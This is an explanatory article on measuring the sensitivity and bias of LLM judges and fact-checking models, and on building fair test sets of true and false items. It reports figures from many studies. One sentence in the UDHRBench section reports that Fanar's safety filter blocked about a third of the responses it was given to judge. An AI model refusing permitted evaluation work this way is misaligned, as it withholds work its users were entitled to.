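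The middle threshold produces the fewest errors when true and false items are equally common. If only 10% of items are false, a threshold of 1 produces errors on 16% of all items, and a threshold of 2 on only 7%. A threshold away from the middle can therefore be sensible if someone chose it deliberately.

### Calculating d′ and the criterion

A tester can work backwards from the two error rates. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. With detection rate D and false-positive rate F, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives the standard formulas:

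d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(D) + z(F)]

The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves. Its values in the table are −1, 0 and +1. The judge is sceptical when c is negative and permissive when c is positive. If a paper treats "correct" as the positive class, the sign of c flips but d′ stays the same.

The judge that flagged 95% of false items and 30% of true ones has a d′ of 2.2 and a c of −0.56. With the same ability and a neutral threshold, it would flag about 86% of false items and 14% of true ones.

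GPT-OSS-120B detects 92% of the errors planted in peer reviews, while Llama-3.3-70B detects 22%. By the formulas, both have a d′ of about 0.6, but the criterion is about −1.1 for GPT-OSS-120B and +1.1 for Llama-3.3-70B, so almost the whole gap in detection rates comes from bias.

A judge can be both able and biased. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether short science answers contained the points on a checklist. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. Its ability (d′) was therefore above 4, but its bias (c) was about +0.9, and its totals were too high by nearly half a point out of ten.

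A rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add half an item to each count of flags and one item to each total. With this correction, GPT-OSS-120B has a d′ of 2.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 has a d′ of 3.7 on the 1,161 real peer reviews. Both estimates are rough because only 20 of those reviews were faulty.

### The ROC curve

The three rows of the first table are points on one receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve of a judge that guesses follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a better judge's curve bends further towards the top left corner. Changing a judge's threshold moves it to another point on the same curve, while improving its ability raises the curve.

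The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the judge finds a random false item more suspicious than a random true one. It is 50% for guessing and 92% when d′ is 2. A judge that gives only verdicts produces just one point on the curve, so a tester who wants the whole curve has to ask for confidence ratings too.

Those ratings can reveal ability that isn't visible in the verdicts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from people or from AI, using five versions of the prompt. No model correctly identified more than 16% of the AI messages. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings gave an AUC between 69% and 90%, depending on the prompt, so it ranked the messages fairly well but set its threshold for calling a message AI far too high. A developer could flag messages at a lower level of confidence and catch many more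 of the AI ones.

Changing the threshold would not make GPT-5.4-mini a useful judge of these messages. Its AUC was between 20% and 34%, which means it usually rated the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. Laubrock notes that a bias towards "human" cannot cause this, because it shifts the judgment of all texts alike.

The simple formulas can mislead when the curves differ in width. Suppose suspicion varies 1.67 times as much among false items as among true ones, with the centres still two units apart. With a threshold of 0, the judge flags 88% of false items and 50% of true ones, which gives a d′ of 1.2. With a threshold of 2, it flags 50% and 2%, which gives a d′ of 2.0. The judge's ability seems to have improved, although only the threshold changed.

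Unequal widths are probably common. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The widths differed in all 42 combinations of three small models, two sets of questions and seven settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Raising the temperature changed both the AUC and the criterion, so it doesn't adjust the threshold alone. When the difference in d′ between two judges is small, comparing their whole curves is safer.

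### Asking the question both ways

Some biases depend on the wording of the question or the answers. A tester can look for these by asking both "is this true?" and "is this false?" about the same item. A judge that gives the same answer to both, whether "yes" or "no", has contradicted itself.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* contains a large test of this kind, with 3,394 English questions about legal texts. One version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked "do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The table converts the replies into the share of questions on which each model accepted the first option, such as "valid":

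| Model | Two options | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

A consistent judge would have the same figure in all three columns. These models seem to have leaned towards rejecting whatever statement the question contained. The paper concludes instead that they prefer the word "no", whatever it means, but the counts do not support that. Answering "no" to "do you disagree?" accepts the statement, so a preference for "no" would make the last column higher than the one before it. The last column is much lower for four models and about the same for GPT-4o. The paper compared the number of "no" answers with how often models had chosen the second option, although "no" stands for the first option in the reversed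 question.

Reversing the question does not expose every sceptical judge. A judge that mistakes a true claim for a false one will answer "no" when asked if it is true and "yes" when asked if it is false, so its answers are consistent. Finding that error requires items with known labels, or pairs of opposite statements like those of Song and colleagues.

Naming a possible answer in the question can also change the result. *FramingQA* (2026) covers facts from law, medicine, finance and robotics, and asks about the same fact sometimes naming the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. Models answered inconsistently. A test set that names the right answer in every question could therefore make a judge seem more consistent than it is.

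### Swapping the answer labels

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, found a bias unrelated to content. They asked Llama 2, a small and now long-outdated model, whether snippets from film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It correctly labelled 100% of the positive snippets and 15% of the negative ones, a pattern that could be mistaken for a bias towards praise.

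When they switched the labels, the model preferred "(B) Negative". To check whether it was just favoring the last option, they also listed B first, and the model still preferred B. With the letters P and N instead, it correctly classified 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones.

Average accuracy on the two kinds rose from 57.5% to 85.5%, but the letter B seems to have changed the model's threshold and not its ability to tell them apart. The second pair of rates implies a d′ of 2.4. A judge with that d′ and a threshold so high that it recognised only 15% of negative snippets would get more than 99.9% of the positive ones right, which matches the first result.

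Newer judges still react to features that should not matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests on judges that compare two responses, including a test that swapped the order of the responses. Averaged over the tests, the median 2026 language model changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o.

Running each item in both orders and with both sets of labels, then averaging the results, cancels a judge's bias toward a particular position or label. Recording how often the verdict flips between these runs is also useful, because verdicts that flip often provide little information about the items.

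### Changing the strictness of the instructions

If a stricter prompt only moves the threshold, the detection rate and the false-positive rate will rise together.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* shows how little overall accuracy reveals about a shift in a judge's bias. Accuracy was 96.6% with the basic prompt and 96.0% with the longest one. But with the longest prompt, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers (about 249, down from 330) and rejected about three times as many correct ones (226, up from 76). Accepted wrong answers therefore fell from 81% of errors to 52%.

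A warning can have the same effect. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether documents were up to date and could consult an incomplete record. With the record, they missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these faults again, and Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed. But the judges also went back to wrongly flagging sound documents made to look suspicious, about as often as they had with the texts alone. Apparently, the warning led them to trust the texts again without making them better at deciding when to trust the record.

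Telling a judge how common fakes are should also shift its threshold, by an amount that can be calculated from probability theory. Laubrock tested this with six open models, each before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Most of the assistants shifted their thresholds too much, while the versions without that training shifted theirs too little. Stating the prevalence in a prompt is therefore a risky way to calibrate a judge.

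### Items with nothing to find

Dark current is the small signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a judge's preference between two identical answers. The researchers gave judges 102 answers, each paired with an exact copy, and let the judges declare a tie.

Two Qwen models declared a tie every time, under both a neutral and a strict prompt. With no errors in 102 pairs, their true error rate is probably below 3%. In a later run with other judges, gpt-oss-120b chose a winner in two of the 102 pairs under the neutral prompt. Llama 3.1 8B tied on all 40 pairs of identical texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only answers. Combining these 120 pairs would have given a false preference rate of 67%, even though the model erred only on blank answers.

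Passing such a test does not show that a judge is any good, because one that always declares a tie would pass. It is the mirror image of a test on fakes alone. Usami and colleagues therefore also paired each of the 102 answers with a worse one and showed each pair twice to each judge under each prompt:

| Judge and prompt | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
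| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

The strict prompt halved Qwen2.5's wrong choices but also eliminated 48 right ones. (One strict verdict from Qwen2.5 was unusable.) Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a tie is. For Qwen3.6, the strict prompt reduced the right choices and increased the wrong ones, so it did not simply make the judge more cautious. Two newer judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, lost only 1 to 2.5 percentage points on the same pairs.

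For a judge that labels single items, the equivalent is a set of items known to be sound, such as a correct proof, a program that passes every test, or a summary copied word for word from its source. The items should resemble those the judge usually labels, since a judge that accepts copies may still reject accurate paraphrases.

### Opposite biases on one task

Different judges can lean in opposite directions on identical work. For Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, the task was grading school mathematics problems against an answer key. They checked 100 decisions by each of three models by hand:

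| Grader | Accepted a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

The paper calls the first column the false-positive rate because it treats "correct" as the positive class. Testing only on wrong answers would have given GPT-4o a perfect score and ranked Gemma last, while testing only on right answers would have reversed that order.

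All of the errors involved units, so the disagreement looks more like a difference over a marking rule than general harshness or leniency. On general-knowledge questions, Gemma's error rates were only 4% and 1%. The grading prompt printed in the paper included "10" and "$10" as an example of equivalent answers, but one example was evidently not enough to settle the rule.

Goldie and colleagues observed that GPT-4o and Gemma ranked the models they graded in the same order but gave them different scores. A biased grader may therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two models, but it is less suitable for measuring how often either model is right.

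The four judges in *UDHRBench* also used very different thresholds for flagging responses that conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts had labelled the responses, and the judges also gave verdicts on 711 borderline ones that the experts had labelled partly aligned. In the table, d′ and c come from the published counts for the detailed prompt, and the last column is the share of borderline responses the judge accepted minus the share it flagged.

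| Judge | Violations flagged | Sound responses flagged | d′ | c | Borderline leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11% | 2.5 | 0.0 | −25 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 9% | 2.3 | +0.2 | −10 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79% | 7% | 2.3 | +0.3 | +6 points |
| Fanar | 26% | 1% | 1.7 | +1.5 | +82 points |
| Fanar, with four examples | 45% | 3% | 1.8 | +1.0 | +52 points |

Fanar, a Qatari model, caught far fewer violations than the others, but weak ability explains only part of this. With a neutral threshold, a model with its d′ of 1.7 would catch about 80% of them. Four worked examples in the prompt raised Fanar's detection rate by 20 points and its F1 score from 0.82 to 0.86, almost entirely by moving the threshold. The small rise in d′ could easily be due to chance. Fanar's figures cover only about two-thirds of the responses, because its safety filter blocked the rest.

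The judges rank in the same order by c as they do on the borderline cases, so a criterion measured on clear items gave a fair idea of how each judge would treat doubtful ones. *UDHRBench* attributes the threshold to the model rather than the prompt, because examples left this order unchanged. But the examples moved Fanar by 29 points, and Markowitz and Levine shifted their models' verdicts much further by changing the theory in the prompt. Each model probably has a default leaning that instructions can strengthen or weaken.

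### Teaching people to be suspicious

Training people against misinformation can raise the same problem. In 2023, the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, online games that teach players the tricks used to spread falsehoods. Using ROC curves, they found that players had become more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling comparable true and fake news apart.

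In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues reported a similar side effect in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones.

Many researchers score such training by subtracting average belief in false news from average belief in true news. Higham and others object that this difference can change when only the reader's threshold for believing a story moves. For example, a reader with a d′ of 2 might believe 98% of true stories and 50% of false ones, a difference of 48 points. If training makes the reader more suspicious, and belief falls to 84% and 16%, the difference grows to 68 points with no gain in ability. If the reader becomes even more suspicious, and belief falls to 50% and 2%, the difference returns to 48 points.

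The difference still measures something useful, because the reader in the middle case does hold a better mix of beliefs. But it cannot show whether the training taught a skill, which matters if people will later see a different mix of true and false news. A later meta-analysis led by Almog Simchon, whose co-authors include prominent supporters of such training, used signal detection theory and found that the training improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The disagreement is not settled, but both sides now test people on true news as well as false.

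## Choosing the true items

A judge's false-positive rate depends on which true items it is tested on, and testers usually choose these less carefully than the fakes. Test sets often have too few true items, many are too easy, and some items labeled true turn out to be false.

### Why archives hold so few true claims

For *Scaling Truth* (2025), Qazi, Khan and colleagues collected 302,288 claims rated by 250 fact-checking organisations. They removed duplicates and every claim with an in-between rating, such as "partially true" or "lacks context". That left 125,215 false claims and 12,178 true ones, so 91% were false.

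Other counts are similar or more lopsided. In the data that Wack and Warren analysed, 8% of verdicts from 39 organisations were "true", and the median share among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) sought 200 claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings, but found only 165 with the top rating between January 2021 and October 2024.

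"True" verdicts are probably rare partly because of how fact-checkers choose claims. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) describes a method for picking claims by the harm they could do, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried since 2024. A newsroom that uses this method will seldom spend time confirming a true claim. Wisconsin Watch is an exception in Wack and Warren's data. It answers questions from readers, and 73.7% of its verdicts are "true".

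### What balancing leaves behind

Qazi and colleagues drew 5,000 claims for their test, roughly in proportion to the languages in the archive. Within each language, they took equal numbers of true and false claims where possible. If a language had too few true claims, they used all of them and made up the difference with false ones. The final sample had 2,967 false and 2,033 true claims in 47 languages.

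Answering "false" every time now scores 59%, down from 91%. The remaining imbalance comes entirely from the languages that were short of true claims. "False" is still more often correct in those languages, so a judge that leans towards "false" will score higher there than in a language with an even mix. A fair comparison between languages therefore needs each language's error rates on both true and false claims.

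The imbalance also affects how to read the errors. The sample of 5,000 contained more false claims than true ones, so a model that abstained at the same rate on both would have produced 46% more abstentions on false claims. Qazi and colleagues observe that when models gave no clear verdict, the claim was more often false, but they rule out the mix as a cause because true and false claims were "evenly distributed". The team did draw equal numbers, 1,056 of each, for a later test on newer claims.

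Cleaning the labels excluded about 104,000 claims, or 43% of those left after removing duplicates, because their ratings were not plainly true or false. The remaining true claims are clear-cut, but people also show judges statements that are mostly true or lack some context. A judge will probably flag those more often than clear-cut true claims.

A tester who can't balance the set should report the score for always giving the same answer next to the judge's score. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) does this for its sample of AVeriTeC claims, where always answering "refuted" would score 66%.

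### Where to find more

The best true items for testing a judge of public claims are ones that people have doubted. X releases the data from Community Notes, the short comments that users write to correct or vouch for posts. In about a fifth of the 3.1 million notes, the user judged the post not misleading. X doesn't display these notes, but a tester can use the posts they refer to as candidates. Each note is one user's opinion, so somebody still has to check the claim. Grok's verdicts can't replace that check. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity re-examine a sample of posts that Grok had called true, Perplexity reached a different verdict on 16% of those it could resolve.

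"True" verdicts from fact-checkers need less checking, and they also concern claims that somebody doubted. There just aren't many, particularly outside the larger languages.

Reputable news outlets can supply any number of true items, and Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) note in *M4FC* that many collections of captioned images take their true items from these outlets. But news photographs can differ from real misinformation in content and resolution, and their captions can differ in style, so a judge could score well by recognising press material.

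The M4FC dataset contains images that 22 fact-checking organisations had investigated, mostly with false claims attached. For the balanced version, the researchers replaced a random half of the false claims with true ones, which GPT-4o wrote from what the fact-checkers had established about the date, place, people and event. The true and false claims therefore use images from the same pool. Their wording is harder to match because GPT-4o wrote the new true claims and people wrote the false ones. Geng and colleagues warn of linguistic biases and recommend using the balanced version only for evaluation.

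For a judge of AI answers or student work, the true items should be real work that an expert has checked in full, because work that nobody has complained about may still contain errors.

### Matching them to the fakes

If the two halves differ in anything besides truth, a judge can score well by responding to that difference.

| Feature | How the halves come to differ | What to do |
|---|---|---|
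| Topic | Fakes about wars and vaccines, true items about geography | For each fake, find a true claim about the same event or person |
| Date | Fakes from this year, true items from an old encyclopedia | Draw both from the same months |
| Length | One-line rumours against full sentences from reports | Choose items so that the ranges of length overlap |
| Style | Posts with slang and typing errors against edited prose | Take both from posts, or have one writer reword both |
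| Source | One collection supplies all the fakes | Take both kinds from every source |

Rewording can change a fact by accident, so the tester has to check the labels again afterwards.

An item's source is easy to overlook when combining datasets. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) merges two collections of scientific claims, SciFact and CliniFact, into a benchmark of 2,035 claims. All 152 contradicted claims come from SciFact and all 1,025 claims without enough evidence come from CliniFact, while supported claims come from both. A program that could tell the collections apart but couldn't check claims would be right 65% of the time if it answered "supported" for SciFact and "not enough evidence" for CliniFact. The best constant answer would be right 50% of the time.

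An easy way to look for such clues is to train a simple word-counting program on part of the test set and see how well it labels the rest. Usmanova and colleagues did this with ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about climate. Given only the claims and no evidence, the program was 60% accurate, compared with 35% for random guessing. Two elaborate systems that searched for evidence scored 37% and 40%. Some of the program's success may be legitimate, because certain phrases are more common in false claims. But a judge that has learned those phrases may flag a true claim as false because it contains them.

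A judge's answers on two closely matched versions of a claim are not statistically independent, because a judge with knowledge of the subject will tend to get both right. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* groups variants of a claim into families and keeps each family together when estimating uncertainty.

### Textbook facts and subtle fakes

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, made fakes by changing a single fact in a source. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, to a 35% rise. Suppose a test combines fakes like this one with true items taken from textbooks, such as "A basketball team has five players on court." A judge that flags every statistic it doesn't recognise would score very well. It would also flag the true report of a 48% rise, but this error wouldn't lower its score because the test contains no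 true items of that kind.

The effect on the false-positive rate can be large. Here are some invented figures for a judge that catches 80% of subtle fakes:

| Kind of true item | Share of the true items in real use | Judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | 20% | 1% |
| Widely reported news | 50% | 10% |
| Surprising or little-known facts | 30% | 40% |

A test that used only textbook facts would give a false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate in real use would be 17.2%. If one item in ten were false, the tester would expect 90% of the judge's flags to be right, but only 34% would be.

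A test with only the hardest true items would err in the other direction and give a figure of 40%. Matching every true item to a subtle fake can have the same effect if most true statements people show the judge are easier. It is safer to include several kinds of true items and give a separate rate for each.

### True items that are hard to accept

Among the hard true items, surprising truths are the easiest to find, because when a fact-checker rates a claim "true", somebody usually thought it might be false. For a judge of student work, the equivalent might be a correct solution that uses an unusual method.

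Testers have to replace the recent true items whenever they test a new model. The claims in Qazi and colleagues' main sample end in June 2023, before the training data of the newest model they tested ends. On a second set of claims, which postdated all the models' training, the models were less accurate when they gave a definite verdict. A newer model may well have seen that second set in training.

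Thinly documented truths include local events and news from countries that the English-language press seldom covers. Qazi and colleagues compared 1,000 claims about richer countries (the "Global North") with 1,000 about poorer ones (the "Global South"), each set half true and half false. For five of the nine models, accuracy on definite verdicts was 6% to 12% lower for the Global South. Most of the larger models also gave definite verdicts much less often for these claims. The figures combine true and false claims, so they don't show how many true ones the models rejected. But they suggest that a test built from American and European news could overstate how well a judge would do elsewhere.

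Clumsy wording can itself make a true item hard to judge. Usmanova and colleagues found that fact-checking systems often answered "not enough information" when a social media post stated a scientific finding informally. One of their examples is "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", for which the search returned an unrelated paper. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester can write a careless version of each true item with the same facts and compare how often the judge flags each version.

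### Errors among the "true" items

Hard true items are the most likely to be mislabeled, so a judge that flags one may have found an error that the tester missed.

Selvam and Ghosh changed facts in source passages and had three models answer questions from the altered versions. The same models then judged the answers against the original passages. An automatic label recorded whether each answer repeated the planted error, and the answers that avoided it served as the true items. The judges flagged these in 209 of 1,087 verdicts, an apparent false-positive rate of 19%.

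A human reviewer then examined 25 of the apparent false alarms, and none was a clear mistake by the judge. In 22 cases the answer contained a real error other than the planted one, in two the automatic label was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer, for instance, avoided the planted error but credited the SEC, the American financial regulator, with an accounting rule that a separate standards board had made.

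One person did this small check, reviewing cases chosen to cover different kinds of answer instead of a random sample. Even with random sampling, finding no false alarms in 25 cases would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. The result also depends on a strict standard, because most of the 209 flags were on answers that refused, said the evidence was insufficient or reported conflicting evidence, and a more lenient reviewer might not call all of these errors. The judges raised no flags in 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original, correct fact.

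Usmanova and colleagues looked at 40 errors by fact-checking systems and attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. Both annotators were language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they agreed on only 72% of the cases. The 38% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean that more than a third of all the test labels were wrong or debatable.

In one of their debatable cases, a claim that a protein "regulates" inflammation was labeled "supported", but the source used the word "modulates", and the system answered "not enough information". A tester should decide whether to drop such items or put them in a separate group before seeing any verdicts, because afterward it is tempting to keep the ones the judge got right.

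### How wrong labels raise the false-positive rate

Suppose that a share e of the items labelled true are really false. The judge flags the rest, a share of 1 − e, at its real false-positive rate, F. It flags the mislabelled ones at its detection rate, D. The test then gives:

measured false-positive rate = (1 − e) × F + e × D

Suppose a test has 1,000 items labeled true, but 5% of them are false. A judge with a false-positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90% would flag 19 of the 950 true items and 45 of the 50 false ones. Its measured false-positive rate would be 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%, more than three times the real rate, because 45 of the 64 flags counted as false alarms are correct.

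Wrong labels do the most damage to judges that are good at finding errors. The next table compares this judge with a worse one, which flags 5% of true items and catches only half of the false ones:

| Share of "true" items that are false | Measured rate, better judge | Measured rate, worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 9.5% |

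Once about 7% of the labels are wrong, the worse judge appears to raise fewer false alarms. If a tester used Grok's "true" verdicts as labels, and Grok was wrong every time Perplexity disagreed (16% of cases), the better judge would have a measured false-alarm rate of about 16%.

Checking the flagged items is a more reliable way to estimate F than solving the formula. The formula requires the tester to know e and D, but e is usually a guess, and errors that the labelers missed are probably harder to detect than the fakes in the other half of the test. In the example, a reviewer would check 64 items instead of 1,000 and remove the 45 that are really false. The judge would then have 19 false alarms among 955 items, or 2.0%. The five false items that the judge accepted would remain in the set, but they hardly change the result.

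The reviewer should not know which items the judge flagged, so the pile should also contain some items the judge accepted. When comparing several judges, the tester should review everything that any of them flagged and remove the same items for all of them. The 45 removed items should not be moved into the false half of the test, because the judge has already flagged every one of them and they would inflate its detection rate.

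## Making or collecting the false items

Fakes made for a test often contain clues that real errors lack, so a judge can catch nearly all the fakes and still miss errors in actual use.

### Three origins

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts tests of hallucination detectors by where the errors come from. Natural errors are mistakes a model made while doing its usual job. Provoked errors, which the paper calls "semi-natural", are also a model's own mistakes, but the testers arranged conditions that made them likely. Synthetic errors are ones that somebody wrote or inserted for the test.

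| Origin | Main cost | What a detection rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | People read many sound items to find each error | How the judge handles the errors of that model on that task |
| Provoked | People still have to label every answer | How it handles genuine errors of the kind the conditions bring out |
| Synthetic | Little, apart from checking that each fake is false | Whether it can catch that kind of alteration |

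*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) collected naturally occurring errors by hand-labelling all 800 answers in 400 conversations between people and chatbots. It found errors in 251 answers, or 31.4%. Collecting rarer errors takes far more reading. Only 1.7% of the real peer reviews that Lin and colleagues checked were faulty, so a tester who wanted 200 faulty reviews would have to read about 11,600.

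The labels also become less certain when nobody planted the error. Three people labelled the first half of Ren and colleagues' conversations, and their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One person labelled the second half alone. The conversations date from 2023, so the errors come from old chatbots. *OptArgus* (2026) tests detectors on the mathematical models that AI systems write for optimisation problems. Its experts recorded only whether each of 6,292 natural outputs was faulty, partly because one output could contain several errors that affected one another.

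Provoked errors are easier to collect. Belikova and Rykov give two examples: PsiloQA, which was made by withholding the text a model needed to answer a question, and HaluEval-Wild, which was made by picking real users' questions that a model was likely to get wrong. Such a set can't show how common errors are. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *HaluEval* that 19.5% of 5,000 ChatGPT answers contained a hallucination. But they had kept only the questions on which three ChatGPT answers differed most, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower.

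Synthetic errors avoid most of this work. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) inserts errors into sound text because natural errors are rare, unpredictable and costly to label. The tester then knows where each error is, and can make new items if a model may have seen the old ones in training.

### How synthetic fakes give themselves away

The easiest way to make a false answer is to take the right answer to another question. Some of these answers don't fit the question at all, such as a composer's name in reply to "When did the bridge open?" Even when the topic matches the question, a swapped answer usually has little to do with the document the judge is checking it against, so a program that measures only whether the two are about the same thing will detect it.

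Length is a second clue when a model writes the fakes and people wrote the true items. For the main part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues took questions with known answers and asked ChatGPT for "a hallucinated answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT then chose the more plausible of two attempts. The instructions allowed the false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, a large difference when the right answer is a single word such as "Conservative". On the question-answering part, a rule that called every answer longer than 27 characters false would have been right 93% of the time, compared with 63% for ChatGPT.

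Having a model write only the wrong options seems to cause similar problems in multiple-choice tests. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a test based partly on human examinations, it was right 39% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

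People leave clues in their wording too. For FEVER, a large but old test of fact-checking systems, people wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). An easy way to make a sentence false is to negate it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" in the training claims were in refuted claims.

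In TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, negation is more common in true answers, unlike in FEVER. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Negation has nothing to do with truth in either test, and a judge that learned from FEVER to distrust "not" would be at a disadvantage on TruthfulQA.

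### Hiding the evidence

Usmanova and colleagues looked for such clues in climate claims by hiding the evidence from a simple program. The same check works on other test sets, for example by hiding the question from a judge of answers. If the judge still does much better than it would by giving every item whichever single label scores best, the items contain clues to the label.

In the classic example, Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, while always giving the same label would have scored 33.3%. A leading system that also read the evidence was only 8 percentage points more accurate. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) left out the claims without enough evidence and found that a newer model was 79% accurate from the claim alone and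 92% accurate with the evidence.

Some of that success could have come from knowledge, since a model trained on Wikipedia may have learned facts that contradict a false claim. Schuster and colleagues therefore also trained a simpler program whose representations of words started out random. It still scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% when the same program started with representations learned from a large body of text. Most of its advantage over always giving the same answer must have come from patterns in the FEVER claims.

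TruthfulQA has a similar history. Its first multiple-choice version put one right answer among several wrong ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, showed that someone following two simple rules could in theory pick the right answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The first rule is to eliminate any answer that, if true, would make another answer true as well. For example, if "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" are both options, neither can be the only right one. The second rule is to pick the odd one out. A program that applied the rules was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with the 22% expected from guessing.

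TruthfulQA's makers replied in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* that they had designed the test for free-form answers. They said they had included many paraphrases among the reference answers for good coverage, which became a problem when people showed a model all the options at once. They released a version with one right and one wrong answer, so neither rule works on it. But Chandak and colleagues' small model, trained on half of the new version, picked the right answer 83% of the time on the other half without seeing the questions.

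*Judging by the Cover* reports that even six crude features, such as length and the number of negations, give 68.9% accuracy on the new version. Removing the pairs that contributed most to this lowered accuracy to 52.2%, close to guessing. The cleaned set keeps 476 of the 790 pairs and ranks 14 models in nearly the same order as the full set. But cleaning against six known features doesn't remove other kinds of clues, so it would be worth running a trained model on the cleaned set too.

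A judge doesn't necessarily use a clue just because the data contains one. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) tested both whether the data contained clues and whether a detector relied on them. They trained the detector on planted errors to spot mistranslations from Sinhala into English. Its AUC was 97% with the Sinhala sentence and 51% without it. A second detector, which they trained on the English alone, reached 85%. The planted errors did leave clues in the English, but the first detector had mostly learned to use the Sinhala source instead.

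A tester should run both checks. A low score from the program trained without the evidence is only weak reassurance, because a better program might find a clue that the first one missed.

### A guarantee that covers only the fakes

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, shows how much the choice of fakes can matter. The detectors in this study check whether an AI answer agrees with the documents it was supposed to be based on, mainly by measuring how similar the two texts are in meaning, and give each answer a suspicion score. For each test set, Sinha set the threshold so that about 95% of several hundred answers known to be false scored above it, without using the true answers.

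| Test set | Where the false answers came from | False answers flagged | True answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Errors in biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by several language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, asked to write false answers | 94.5% | 100% |

The detection rates are nearly the same in every row, by design. The detector made no false alarms on the swapped answers, but it flagged every true answer on HaluEval.

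The guarantee still held formally. It means that the detector will flag about 95% of new false answers, provided they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Because it doesn't cover true answers, a detector that flags everything satisfies it. Sinha makes this point too, calling the guarantee "operationally meaningless" in such cases.

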